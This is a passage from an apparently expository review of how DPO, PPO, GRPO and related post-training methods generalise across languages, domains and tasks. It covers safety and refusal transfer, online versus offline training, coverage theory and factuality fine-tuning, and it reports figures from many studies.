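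If transfer depends on shared neurons, it should be weaker in languages that the model represents differently from English. One study tested this using 200 toxic prompts in parallel translation, measuring how often mGPT's representation of a prompt could be used to find its English version. Toxicity tended to fall more after DPO in languages where this worked more often (a correlation of 0.73). It fell most in Spanish, Dutch, German and similar languages, and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. Those last four also had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data, so the amount of pretraining text and a language's similarity to English may both matter.

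### Why refusals carry over less well

Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that training models to refuse harmful requests in English gave much weaker protection in other languages. Later work on refusals found some of the same mechanisms. *Who Transfers Safety?* looked for neurons that support safety in several languages, and a follow-up extended this to whole pathways through the network.

 

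*Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) targeted the shared neurons in training and compared the results with DPO, KTO and ORPO. The follow-up, *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), reports that languages with less training data share a small set of safety pathways with languages such as English. Models are safer to begin with in the languages that share more of these pathways, and they lose more of that safety when researchers switch the shared pathways off.

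However, there are limits to how much of a gain carries over. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) tests DPO on Qwen-3-8B, with training queries in several languages. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

| | Italian | Bengali | Swahili | Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 13.97 | 22.22 | 94.92 | 19.68 |
| After DPO | 8.89 | 15.56 | 94.92 | 23.17 |

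DPO made the model safer in Italian and Bengali but slightly less safe in Javanese. It made no difference in Swahili, where the model had almost no defence against harmful requests. The average success rate of these requests across all the languages fell from 21.68 to 19.53 per cent, which hides the failure in Swahili. Llama 3 8B was also weak in Swahili, where harmful requests succeeded 53 per cent of the time after DPO, compared with less than 10 per cent in the other seven languages listed.

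The language that supplies the training signal matters too. *MPO* (2025) describes a method that takes the difference in reward between a safe and an unsafe answer in a model's strongest language and trains the model to match it in other languages. Using Arabic, Swahili or Bengali as the source instead didn't improve safety in the other languages to any useful degree. For Qwen2.5, which is strong in both Chinese and English, Chinese worked better. Data from a stronger model can also make a model less safe. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a case where copying a teacher's refusals without filtering them raised the success rate of attacks by up to 16.6 points, because some of the refusals were ambiguous.

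Gains in general answer quality seem to carry over between languages more easily. *CroCo* (2026) applied DPO to answers the models had written themselves, using a reward model trained only on English preferences to choose the pairs. Performance improved in most languages. The paper's explanation is that DPO needs only the correct ranking of two answers in the same language, so it doesn't matter if the reward model scores every Swahili answer below every English one.

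### What the successful cases have in common

Reductions in toxicity may transfer well because the model can make them without first deciding what kind of request it has received. Making a few neurons less active has the same effect in any context that would have activated them. To refuse, however, the model must first recognise that a request is harmful. If it doesn't recognise a harmful request in Swahili, it won't apply the refusals it learned in English. This explanation is an inference from the two sets of results, and nobody in these experiments compared the two behaviours in the same model with the same amount of data.

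The domain tests fit this account fairly well. Reddit pairs can teach a model to keep the main points and leave out the rest, which also helps with news articles, but they can't teach it the conventions of a news summary. That may be why adding news articles to SFT helped so much. The engineering-style cooking answers show that an unwanted habit can transfer just as easily as a useful one when the new prompts resemble the old. In OLMo's safety test, damage transferred just as easily between similar prompts.

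Li and colleagues' retrieval test can roughly predict, before training, how well a gain will transfer between languages, but it relies on pairs of sentences that mean the same thing, such as translations. Reddit posts and news articles don't come in such pairs, and neither do biographies and one-word factual answers, so the test can't predict transfer between them.

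## Does training on the model's own new answers generalise better?

Online training usually beats offline training on tasks similar to the training data, but there is much less evidence that it does so on unfamiliar tasks. The summarisation test by Karouzos and colleagues is inconclusive. Llama did better on news after PPO or GRPO than after most offline runs, but the best DPO run nearly matched them.

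### What online training can correct

Suppose a model trained on pairs of biographies starts to end each biography it writes with an invented award. If none of the stored answers ends this way, offline DPO has no example that would teach the model to avoid such endings. In online training, the model writes new biographies that include the invented awards, and a reward model scores them. If the scores are low, the next update makes such endings less likely.

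RLHF also applies its KL penalty to these new answers, whereas offline DPO compares the policy with the reference model only on the stored answers, as in the earlier three-answer example.

Developers can run DPO online too, using a reward model or a program to choose new pairs from the policy's latest answers. They can collect new answers at every step, every hundred steps or in a few large rounds. Online training can only correct faults that the reward model or program detects. If the reward model scores answers with invented awards highly, training would make the policy invent them more often.

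### Early results

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared PPO with SFT using LLaMA 7B. PPO did better than SFT on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. When models trained on Reddit summaries had to summarise news, though, performance fell by a similar amount with both methods. PPO's performance fell much less than SFT's only on the hardest test, in which each prompt contained several instructions that built on one another.

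The comparison didn't include DPO, so it shows an advantage over imitation but not over offline preference training. It did include best-of-16, in which the SFT model generates 16 answers and a reward model picks one. Best-of-16 beat PPO on both Reddit and news summaries without further training of the policy. The reward model ranked 75.8 per cent of Reddit pairs and 71.6 per cent of news pairs correctly, so it generalised well to the new domain. A good reward model could therefore provide the benefit for summaries without online training.

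PPO also made summaries of the same post much more alike. Kirk and colleagues tried to restore variety with a larger KL penalty, which should keep the policy closer to the more varied SFT model, but both quality and variety fell.

Xu and colleagues, who devised the three-answer example, compared DPO with PPO on real data in 2024. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on general instructions, then trained it on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. Another model scored helpfulness, with zero meaning that the trained model was as helpful as one the dataset's creators had released.

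| Training | Safe answers (%) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6 | −2.62 |
| DPO from that model | 55.4 | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on the dataset's safe answers | 71.8 | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8 | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8 | −2.86 |
| DPO on the model's own answers, round 1 | 86.7 | −3.22 |
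| Round 2 | 99.7 | −3.27 |
| Round 4 | 99.9 | −2.96 |
| PPO from the general-instruction model | 99.5 | 1.69 |

DPO did badly when the starting model had not been trained on answers like those in the preference pairs, while PPO reached a safety rate of 99.5 per cent from the same starting model. Repeated DPO was as safe as PPO but much less helpful.

The new answers may not explain the whole rise from 71.8 to 99.9 per cent, because repeated DPO also replaced the dataset's labels with a reward model's and updated the reference model after every round. Filtering the stored pairs, without adding any new answers, raised safety to 95.8 per cent, more than the first round of new answers did. Much of DPO's trouble therefore came from pairs in which both answers were safe or both unsafe, as in the refusal experiment described earlier.

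The gaps between methods were wider on competitive programming. Code Llama 34B generated 1,000 programs for each problem and submitted ten that had passed the public tests. It solved 15.2 per cent of problems after SFT, 22.4 per cent after PPO, 3.2 per cent after repeated DPO and none after offline DPO, which often produced meaningless code. PPO and repeated DPO both checked programs against test cases, so a poor reward model can't explain why repeated DPO did worse than SFT.

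In a related test on APPS, another set of programming problems, the new pairs didn't always consist of the model's own answers. If the model failed to write a correct program, Xu and colleagues used the dataset's solution as the chosen answer, which brought back some of the response shift that new answers are meant to remove. PPO also needed a lot of tuning. An early version with small batches solved 18.0 per cent of the introductory APPS problems, well below the SFT model's 38.6 per cent. PPO reached 44.4 per cent only after they normalised the reward signal, enlarged the batches and slowly updated the reference model towards the policy.

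### What the data need to cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give a theoretical reason for DPO to depend more on its dataset. They assume that the stored answers come from the reference model and measure coverage by the ratio

```
π(y | x) / ref(y | x)
```

If the reference model gives an answer with a probability of one in a thousand, a policy that always gives that answer is 1,000 times as likely to produce it. The largest such ratio limits how much errors can grow when the policy moves away from the data. A reward that is wrong only for very rare answers looks accurate on the dataset, but it can be very wrong for a policy that always gives those answers.

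They prove these limits on how far each method's policy falls short of the best possible one:

```
offline DPO:   shortfall ≤ constant × C_global × √error
online RLHF:   shortfall ≤ constant × C_local × √error
```

Here "error" is the average squared error of the reward on answers like those in the data. C_global is the largest ratio that any policy could reach, and C_local is the largest among policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Offline DPO therefore needs data that cover every possible answer, while RLHF only needs the data to cover answers that policies fairly close to the reference model would give.

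RLHF has the weaker requirement because its KL penalty applies to the answers the policy generates. The reference model has a KL divergence of zero from itself, so the RLHF policy can only beat it if its gain in reward exceeds its KL penalty. If all rewards lie between −R and R, the gain is at most 2R, so the KL divergence can't exceed 2R/β. The proof fails without a limit on rewards, since a reward model could then score an unseen answer highly enough to outweigh any penalty.

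One guarantee is stronger than the other in theory, but we can conclude little about real models from either. An answer with a log-probability of −100 under the reference model is enough to make C_global about 10^43. C_local can be enormous too. With R at 1 and β at 0.1, the KL divergence can be as high as 20, which allows a policy to always give an answer that the reference model gives once in 485 million attempts. The proofs also assume that training and test prompts come from the same distribution, so they apply to response shift but offer no guarantee on a new task.

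DPO can still work without full coverage if answers share features. In an example adapted from Song and colleagues, a model can write an accurate biography, one with some errors or one with many, each with probability one third. The training data has only one pair, in which the biography with some errors is chosen over the one with many. If the model learns from this pair to avoid errors in general, the probabilities might become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The chosen answer becomes less likely, but the accurate biography, which was not in the data, becomes more likely. This is the harmless kind of likelihood displacement, and it depends on the model learning the right feature.

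Song and colleagues tested the role of the KL penalty by keeping DPO's stored pairs and adding a penalty calculated on the model's new answers, without a reward model. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, this raised the win rate on Reddit summaries from 44.4 to 50.5 per cent and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. In a chat experiment, ordinary DPO lowered Llama 3 8B's score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, from 8.10 to 7.75, while the version with the penalty scored 8.09. The summarisation model still had a lower win rate than PPO, so the penalty probably accounts for only part of PPO's advantage.

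Training on the model's new answers can also improve the next round of data. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses DPO in a simplified linear model. With a fixed dataset, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so halving the error takes four times as many pairs. If each round improves the policy, its next answers cover the good answers better, and the error can shrink much faster.

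### Is checking easier than writing?

Coverage doesn't explain why online training helps when its feedback comes from a reward model trained on the same pairs as DPO. Swamy and colleagues used Reddit summaries to test the explanation mentioned earlier, that checking an answer is often easier than writing one.

Offline and online training used the same DPO loss, starting model and number of updates, so the algorithm couldn't cause any difference in their results. For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became a pair. Online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's, and the lead stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the training data.

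Several other explanations fit the results poorly. Running offline DPO for twice as long didn't close the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples simply make the policy easier to train. A much smaller reward model picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the size of the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

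Their explanation also predicts that the advantage should disappear when checking an answer is no easier than writing one. They tested this on two tasks. In the first, writing two-word summaries, online DPO added about one point at most. In the second, summaries were scored by how many words they shared, in order, with a particular human-written summary. Checking an answer well would require the human summary itself, which a model could then simply output. Online training gave no improvement on this task.

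These results fit the prediction, but they also fit other explanations. There are far fewer sensible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers a larger share of them, and coverage theory would also predict a smaller gap. In the word-matching task, the reward model had no access to the human summary of a new post, so its feedback may have been too poor to help. The experiments show convincingly that online training can help without new human judgements, but the evidence for why it helps is weaker.

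### How new do the answers need to be?

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often the model wrote new answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems, using a program to check the solutions, and separately on chat prompts, using a reward model to score the answers. Even the offline pairs contained the model's own answers, written before training began. The chat figures are length-adjusted win rates judged by GPT-4.

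| Training | Mathematics (Math500, %) | Chat (AlpacaEval, %) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| DPO, new answers every 100 steps | 58.9 | |
| DPO, new answers every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| DPO, new answers every step | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 |

Offline DPO did worse than online DPO even though its answers came from the model being trained, so preference pairs can go out of date during training. On mathematics, though, updating the answers every 100 steps worked as well as updating them at every step, within the margin of error. In chat, online DPO led offline DPO by 30 points with one judge and by 22 with GPT-4o.

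This is a cleaner comparison than the one on SafeRLHF because the offline and online runs used the same loss and source of feedback. Online DPO also did about as well as GRPO on a task with checkable answers, which differs from the result of the programming tests. Whether a method collects new answers may therefore matter more than whether it uses DPO or reinforcement learning. However, the test questions were mathematics and chat, like the training prompts.

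### Results outside the training task

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then tested them on other tasks. The preference pairs for DPO came from the models' own answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 31.2 per cent on GSM8K before training, 49.1 after DPO, 54.4 after SFT and 58.0 after a version of GRPO.

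The nine-point advantage of online training over DPO didn't carry over to other benchmarks. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, all five methods tested finished within 0.54 points of one another, and the GRPO version dropped from first place to fourth. On three general reasoning benchmarks, every method's average was within 0.3 points of the untrained model's. Li suggests that the methods differed mainly in how well they taught the model to format its answers as GSM8K requires, which would explain why the differences disappeared elsewhere.

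Online training can help a model keep to a required format on unfamiliar inputs, though. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) trained a model to adjust sound settings through conversation and give its output in a fixed format. On an OOD test set, the DPO models often broke the format when β was low, while the GRPO models followed it every time, even with no KL penalty. GRPO training gave any answer in the wrong format a reward of −1. A program can check the format of any answer, however unfamiliar the request, so this is an especially easy case for online training.

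A study of models' internal representations might seem to offer a more general reason to expect DPO to transfer badly. Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, published in 2025, measured effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which a model's representations vary:

```
effective rank = exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ )
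```

Here pᵢ is the share of the variation that lies in direction i. Four equal shares give a rank of 4, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2. In Tülu 3.1, an open 8-billion-parameter model, the rank rose during SFT and DPO but fell during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues say in their abstract that SFT and DPO make models less robust out of distribution, but they tested robustness only for SFT. They applied SFT to versions of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with different amounts of pretraining. With more pretraining, the fine-tuned models did better on data like the SFT data and worse on another chat dataset. For DPO they measured only the change in rank, and they describe their findings as mainly correlational, so a higher rank after DPO isn't evidence that DPO transfers badly.

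The results for reinforcement learning were also mixed. On competition mathematics, the model trained with it was more likely than the DPO model to solve a problem within 16 attempts, but less likely within 256. It had become better at finding some solutions but could no longer find others that the DPO model could.

### The case for offline DPO

Online training has to keep generating and scoring new answers, which takes a lot of compute when each answer has many steps. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes using offline DPO to avoid this when training research agents, which are models that carry out long searches for information. An SFT model made several attempts at each task, and a stronger model scored them. Pairing each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst gave four pairs per task and about 21,000 in total. These pairs start out close to what the policy writes, but become less so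 as the policy changes.

Offline DPO is also less likely than online training to fail completely when the settings or algorithm are poorly chosen, although it did collapse on competitive programming. In Li's tests on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the online method CISPO lowered the GSM8K score from 31.2 to 5.2 per cent, while all the main offline methods raised it. On the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, the online GRPO version scored 32.5 per cent, no better than DPO's 34.0. DPO also raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 75.8 to 83.9 per cent, but Li didn't run an online method at that size.

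Developers can get much of the benefit of both fixed and continually updated answers by updating them occasionally. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that updating less often makes it easier to generate answers in parallel, and their mathematics results suggest that it need not reduce accuracy.

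## Does training for accuracy on one kind of question improve accuracy on others?

Developers can train a model for accuracy by building preference pairs in which the chosen answer contains a smaller share of errors. This works well on new questions of the same kind. On other kinds of question, results range from clear gains to large losses, and some of the gains come from models giving less information.

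### How to make preference pairs for accuracy

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that much later work builds on. A language model writes several answers to the same prompt, such as ten short biographies of one person. Each answer gets a FActScore, here the share of its claims that the person's Wikipedia article supports. In each pair of answers with different scores, the higher-scoring one becomes the chosen answer. Ten biographies give up to 45 pairs without any human labels, and DPO trains the model on them as usual.

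They also tried scoring answers without a reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, so "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" would become "Where was Marie Curie born?" A base model then answered the question 20 times. If its most common answer came up 16 times, the claim scored 0.8. This relies on a model's answers being more consistent when they are correct.

Researchers trained Llama 2 7B on two tasks, writing biographies and answering medical questions, and tested it on people and medical conditions it hadn't seen in training. The table gives the average number of claims per answer.

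| Training | Biographies: correct | Incorrect | Accuracy (%) | Medical: correct | Incorrect | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.19 | 5.19 | 70.1 | 11.75 | 6.75 | 63.5 |
| DPO, scored with Wikipedia | 17.06 | 2.00 | 89.5 | 12.53 | 3.47 | 78.3 |
| DPO, scored by consistency | 11.31 | 2.06 | 84.6 | 11.41 | 4.80 | 70.4 |

When trained with Wikipedia scores, the model made fewer errors and stated more correct facts. People who checked answers from an older Llama model found a similar improvement, from 58 to 85 per cent on biographies and from 66 to 84 per cent on medical questions. The improvement was therefore not limited to the automatic checker's scores. The gains were smaller when training started from the chat version of Llama 2, at eight points on biographies and five on medical questions.

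Tian and colleagues didn't test whether training on preference pairs from one task improves accuracy on another. They chose the pairs only for accuracy, but noticed that the trained models also wrote in simpler sentences and a less conversational style. Such pairs can therefore teach other habits, which a model might carry over to other tasks.

### From biographies to other questions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, tested transfer directly. They trained the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on about 2,700 pairs of biographies that each model had written itself. They used DPO, IPO, KTO, CPO and RSO, though their RSO was simply DPO with a hinge loss, without the rejection sampling. They then ran four tests:

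- 44 new biographies
- 100 open-ended requests, such as explaining what a company does and who runs it
- 986 questions with a false premise, which the model should point out
- 946 short questions about particular people and things, such as which languages the actor Mila Kunis spoke as a child

One false-premise question asks why Albert Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics, but he won the 1921 prize. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after DPO.

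| Test | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 82.11 | 87.35 | 86.37 | 91.94 |
| Open-ended requests | 60.37 | 62.37 | 69.14 | 72.32 |
| False premises | 22.99 | 36.18 | 82.91 | 56.01 |
| Short questions | 68.09 | 65.11 | 74.29 | 70.21 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that accuracy on unfamiliar tasks either barely improves or gets worse. Open-ended answers improved in nine of the ten runs (two models and five methods), by four points at most. But biographies improved by at most about seven points, so there was little gain to carry over. With DPO, the open-ended gain was 38 per cent of the biography gain on Llama 2 and 57 per cent on Llama 3.

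The failure is clearer on short questions, where accuracy fell in all ten runs, by between 0.3 and 18 points. On false premises, Llama 2 improved with every method, while Llama 3 got worse with every method except IPO. The largest fall in the average over all four tests that Yuan and colleagues report is 8.47 points, for Llama 3 after RSO. On false premises alone, the same model fell from 82.91 to 47.26 per cent.

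A model can do well on the false-premise test just by objecting more often, because every question in it contains a mistake. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, studied methods that fact-check a question's assumptions. They found that methods that do better on false-premise questions tend to do worse on ordinary ones, and that weak checks rejected true assumptions as well as false ones. Six of the ten runs show the same pattern, with more false premises caught and fewer short questions answered correctly. In the other four, including Llama 3 with DPO, both scores fell, so objecting more often can't explain those results.

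### Did the models change too little?

Yuan and colleagues consider two explanations for the poor results. Under-alignment means training barely changed how the model answers unfamiliar questions. Over-alignment means the model learned features of the training data unrelated to accuracy, such as vague praise in biographies, and uses them where they don't belong.

To decide between these explanations, they measured how much training had changed each model's choice of words. They took an answer from the trained model and, at each position, gave the original model the same preceding text. They counted a token as shifted if the original model ranked it lower than the trained model did. For example, "physics" is a shifted token if it is the trained model's first choice after "She studied" but the original model's third. In Llama 2's answers, shifted tokens were about a third as common on open-ended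 requests as in biographies. They concluded that under-alignment was the main cause of the failures.

This is a reasonable explanation for why open-ended answers improved so little, but it doesn't explain the falls in accuracy. The test compared biographies with open-ended requests, where Llama 2's accuracy had risen slightly. It didn't include short questions, false premises or Llama 3, which had the largest falls.

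A model also can't become less accurate merely because training hardly changed it. After DPO, Llama 3's score on false premises was 27 points lower, so at least 265 of its 986 answers went from right to wrong. The number of shifted tokens is also a poor measure of harm to accuracy. Changing "Warsaw" to "Paris" shifts one token and makes a short answer wrong, while rewording a biography can shift dozens of tokens without changing any facts.

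Another of their experiments provides evidence against under-alignment on short questions. When they trained Llama 2 on more biography pairs, its accuracy on short questions dropped sharply, while its scores on biographies and open-ended requests soon levelled off. If the problem had been that training changed the model too little, more training data should have helped.

### Pairs about single facts

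Yuan and colleagues thought comparing whole biographies was too coarse. If one biography contains 30 correct claims and another 27, the label doesn't show which claims made the difference. They therefore added pairs about single facts.

They split the biographies into claims and asked the model several times whether each claim was true. They kept only the claims it judged correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others, meaning it half knew them. They turned each one into a pair, with a prompt asking whether the claim is true, the correct verdict as the chosen answer and the wrong verdict as the rejected answer. This gave 2,063 extra pairs for each model. For comparison, they made pairs from trivia questions about the same famous people, again using facts the model half knew. Here are Llama 3's results with DPO, in per cent.

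| Test | Untrained | Biographies only | With single facts | With trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 86.37 | 91.94 | 90.69 | 91.79 |
| Open-ended requests | 69.14 | 72.32 | 69.49 | 71.68 |
| False premises | 82.91 | 56.01 | 67.30 | 50.21 |
| Short questions | 74.29 | 70.21 | 77.27 | 77.90 |
| Average | 78.18 | 72.62 | 76.19 | 72.90 |

They report that single-fact pairs improve performance by 3.45 per cent on average. This figure matches their results only when the comparison is with the untrained models. Most of the gain is on Llama 2, whose average rose by about six points, while Llama 3's rose by about one. With DPO, Llama 3 still scored two points lower than it had before training.

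The extra pairs helped most on tests that resembled them. Adding trivia pairs to the biographies raised accuracy on short questions in all ten runs but lowered it on false-premise questions in all ten. Single-fact pairs train the model to judge whether a claim is true, which is close to what a false-premise question requires. With every training method on Llama 3, they raised accuracy on false-premise questions (from 65.93 to 96.80 per cent with KTO) but made open-ended answers less accurate. Much of the improvement may therefore come from making the training data more like the tests, and less from a better general sense of what is true.

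### Transfer after training by imitation

Newman and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, found much stronger transfer with SFT. They had a model write biographies, plot summaries or explanations of medical terms, removed the claims that looked false, and trained the same model on what was left. If nothing was left, they trained it to refuse. To find false claims, they used a simple classifier that predicts whether a claim is true from the model's internal representation of it.

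Mistral 7B reached 76.6 per cent accuracy on biographies after training on its own filtered text and 54.9 per cent after training on Wikipedia text, even though Wikipedia is more accurate. The likely reason is that imitating unfamiliar facts trains a model to state facts it hasn't learned.

The table shows accuracy in per cent when they trained a model on one domain and tested it on all three.

| Model and test | Untrained | Trained on biographies | Trained on plots | Trained on medical terms |
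|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, biographies | 29.6 | 76.6 | 68.6 | 56.8 |
| Mistral, plots | 13.6 | 59.7 | 70.9 | 54.1 |
| Mistral, medical terms | 34.6 | 53.6 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| Llama 2, biographies | 31.6 | 65.9 | 55.2 | 49.2 |
| Llama 2, plots | 47.4 | 53.2 | 59.2 | 46.4 |
| Llama 2, medical terms | 33.2 | 49.2 | 45.2 | 65.1 |

Training on one domain raised accuracy on another by between 6 and 46 points in eleven of the twelve cases. Accuracy fell only when Llama 2 was trained on medical terms and tested on plots.

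However, the models now said much less. On biographies, Mistral's answers shrank from 63 claims to about 10, and its refusal rate rose from 1 to 29 per cent. Its typical biography went from roughly 19 correct and 44 incorrect claims to 8 correct and 2 or 3 incorrect. A reader who can't check the claims would probably prefer the shorter version, but it leaves out more than half of the correct information. Newman and colleagues caused some of this shortening by capping the number of claims in the training texts, which they did to compare their filters fairly.

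Shorter answers also tend to be more accurate, however their claims are chosen. When Newman and colleagues kept the same number of claims but chose them at random, Mistral still reached 53.4 per cent accuracy on biographies. About half of its 47-point gain therefore didn't depend on choosing accurate claims. The researchers didn't repeat this check across domains, so brevity and refusals could explain much of the transfer. After training on plots, for example, Mistral refused to write 44.5 per cent of biographies.

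Training Mistral on biographies raised its accuracy on plot summaries by 46 points. This gain is harder to dismiss because the summaries had about ten claims both before and after training, and the model refused only 2.5 per cent of requests. But before this training Mistral scored only 13.6 per cent, far below Llama 2's 47.4, so it may have had trouble with the task itself. Llama 2 gained only six points from the same training.

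These results are compatible with those of Yuan and colleagues. All three domains call for a long description of one subject, much like the open-ended requests on which accuracy also rose slightly after training on biographies. Newman and colleagues didn't test short questions, on which Yuan and colleagues found the consistent losses.

### More varied topics

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, addressed the coarseness of whole-answer preferences in a different way. Ordinary DPO raises the probability of errors in the chosen answer and lowers the probability of correct sentences in the rejected one. Mask-DPO leaves both out of the loss. With s as the change in log-probability since the start of training, as before, the loss for one pair is

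```
−log σ( β × s(correct sentences of y_w)  −  β × s(incorrect sentences of y_l) )
```

The Mask-DPO paper trained Llama 3.1 8B on 8,046 questions about 2,682 topics. On new topics from the same dataset, accuracy rose from 49.19 to 77.53 per cent, compared with 68.44 per cent for DPO without the mask. On biographies, which weren't in the training data, it rose from 30.29 to 39.39 per cent. The paper's version of Tian and colleagues' method reached 37.97 per cent on biographies, so masking may have added little there. After Mask-DPO training, the number of correct facts per biography fell from 16.83 to 12.16.

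These figures make the transfer look weaker than it was. The 28-point gain within the dataset was scored by the same automatic annotator that chose the training pairs. On FActScore, which Gu and colleagues also used for the biographies, the gain was six points within the dataset and nine on biographies, so accuracy improved at least as much outside the training domain as inside it.

Variety in the training topics seems to help. With 2,682 questions in total, accuracy on new topics was 69.03 per cent when each question covered a different topic and 65.04 per cent when there were three questions on each of 894 topics. Similarity to the test topics matters as well. Gu and colleagues split the training topics by how similar Llama's internal representations of them were to those of the test topics. Accuracy was 73.43 per cent after training on the more similar half and 68.94 per cent after training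 on the less similar half, compared with about 71 per cent for two random halves. The split made little difference when they measured similarity with another model's representations, so topics that seem related to a person, or to another model, may not be the ones that help.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) also used varied questions to train Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering, first with SFT and then with DPO on 3,700 pairs. Average accuracy across six sets of long-answer prompts rose from 45.0 per cent to 55.9 after SFT and 67.8 after DPO, and the number of correct claims per answer rose slightly. On the prompt set from which Yuan and colleagues took their open-ended requests, accuracy rose by 22 points, compared with 2 or 3 for DPO on biographies. The wider range of questions may not explain the whole difference, because the two experiments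 also used different models and accuracy checks, and only Chen and colleagues' model reasoned first.

DPO's more accurate answers were often less useful. A GPT-4o judge preferred them to the original model's answers only 37.8 per cent of the time. In early experiments with online training, one model was asked who Leon Wildes was and replied that he was an immigration lawyer, then listed correct facts about immigration law. GRPO with a reward for accuracy alone had a win rate of 43.5 per cent. Adding a reward for relevant, helpful answers raised it to 54.4 per cent, with accuracy still at about 68 per cent. The added reward therefore contributed more to the improvement in win rate over DPO than online training did.

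### Between long and short answers

Training on general chat can improve accuracy on short questions if the preference labels account for errors. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, marked each answer in a chat dataset as accurate or not and swapped the preference labels wherever the chosen answer contained errors and the rejected one didn't. They also changed the loss to require a wider margin between accurate and inaccurate answers. They tested Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. Its score on the version with one correct option rose from 50.0 to 58.5 per cent, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2. This test measures only how the model ranks ready-made answers, not how well it writes its own.

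Training for accuracy may reduce errors on short questions by making a model more willing to say "I don't know". Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained Qwen3-8B on ordinary users' prompts with online reinforcement learning. An answer earned a reward of one if a checker found nothing in it that contradicted web documents, and zero otherwise. On short questions where the model could decline to answer, the share of wrong answers fell from 60.6 to 27.6 per cent. When it had to guess, its accuracy stayed about the same, so it seems to have learned when to decline rather than more facts. They also trained the model with DPO, which reduced errors in long answers by much less than their reinforcement learning method did.

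*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison so far, found almost no gain on either kind of question. It applied five published methods to the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. Three of the methods train on long answers and two on short ones. FactGRPO is the online method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. The figures are in per cent.

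| Method | Trained on | SimpleQA, correct | TruthfulQA, correct | Biographies, claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | | 3.4 | 41.6 | 35.1 |
| FLAME (SFT and DPO) | Long answers | 3.2 | 42.4 | 33.8 |
| FactAlign (KTO) | Long answers | 3.2 | 43.5 | 34.3 |
| FactGRPO (a version of GRPO) | Long answers | 5.2 | 23.1 | 34.2 |
| KnowRL (GRPO) | Short answers | 3.2 | 40.3 | 28.1 |
| FAITH (PPO) | Short answers | 4.9 | 17.0 | 37.4 |

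The two offline methods, FLAME and FactAlign, barely changed the accuracy of short answers. Training on short answers did not improve long ones. KnowRL made biographies less accurate, and FAITH's high score comes from answers so brief that they averaged fewer than one claim each.

Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, updated only a small set of added weights and used less training than the original papers. They trained FactGRPO for a tenth of its published number of steps. The results therefore show that a modest amount of this training does little, but the full methods could still work. When the team rebuilt FLAME with a 70-billion-parameter model, as in the original work, its biographies were more accurate than the published ones, but its win rate on general instructions was 37.7 per cent, compared with the published 51.2 per cent.

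They also found that how researchers check claims can affect measured accuracy more than the training method does. Checking the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered scores by about 20 points for every method that produced long answers, and changed how the methods ranked. The automatic checker may reject a true claim because it failed to find the evidence. Two people who independently reviewed a sample of claims agreed with 97 per cent of the checker's acceptances but only 65 per cent of its rejections. A model that learns to state only well-documented facts could therefore score higher without making fewer mistakes.

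## How often does training for other goals make factual answers worse?

Developers mostly use DPO to make a model more helpful, safer or more pleasant to talk to. In published comparisons, DPO training for these goals has usually changed scores on factual tests by a few points, and has raised them at least as often as it lowered them. Some kinds of fine-tuning have caused larger losses, including in a well-known experiment that trained models to be warm and friendly without using DPO.

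### What a lower score can mean

Accuracy can fall because the model gives more wrong answers, declines to answer more often, or writes longer answers with more claims and therefore more errors.

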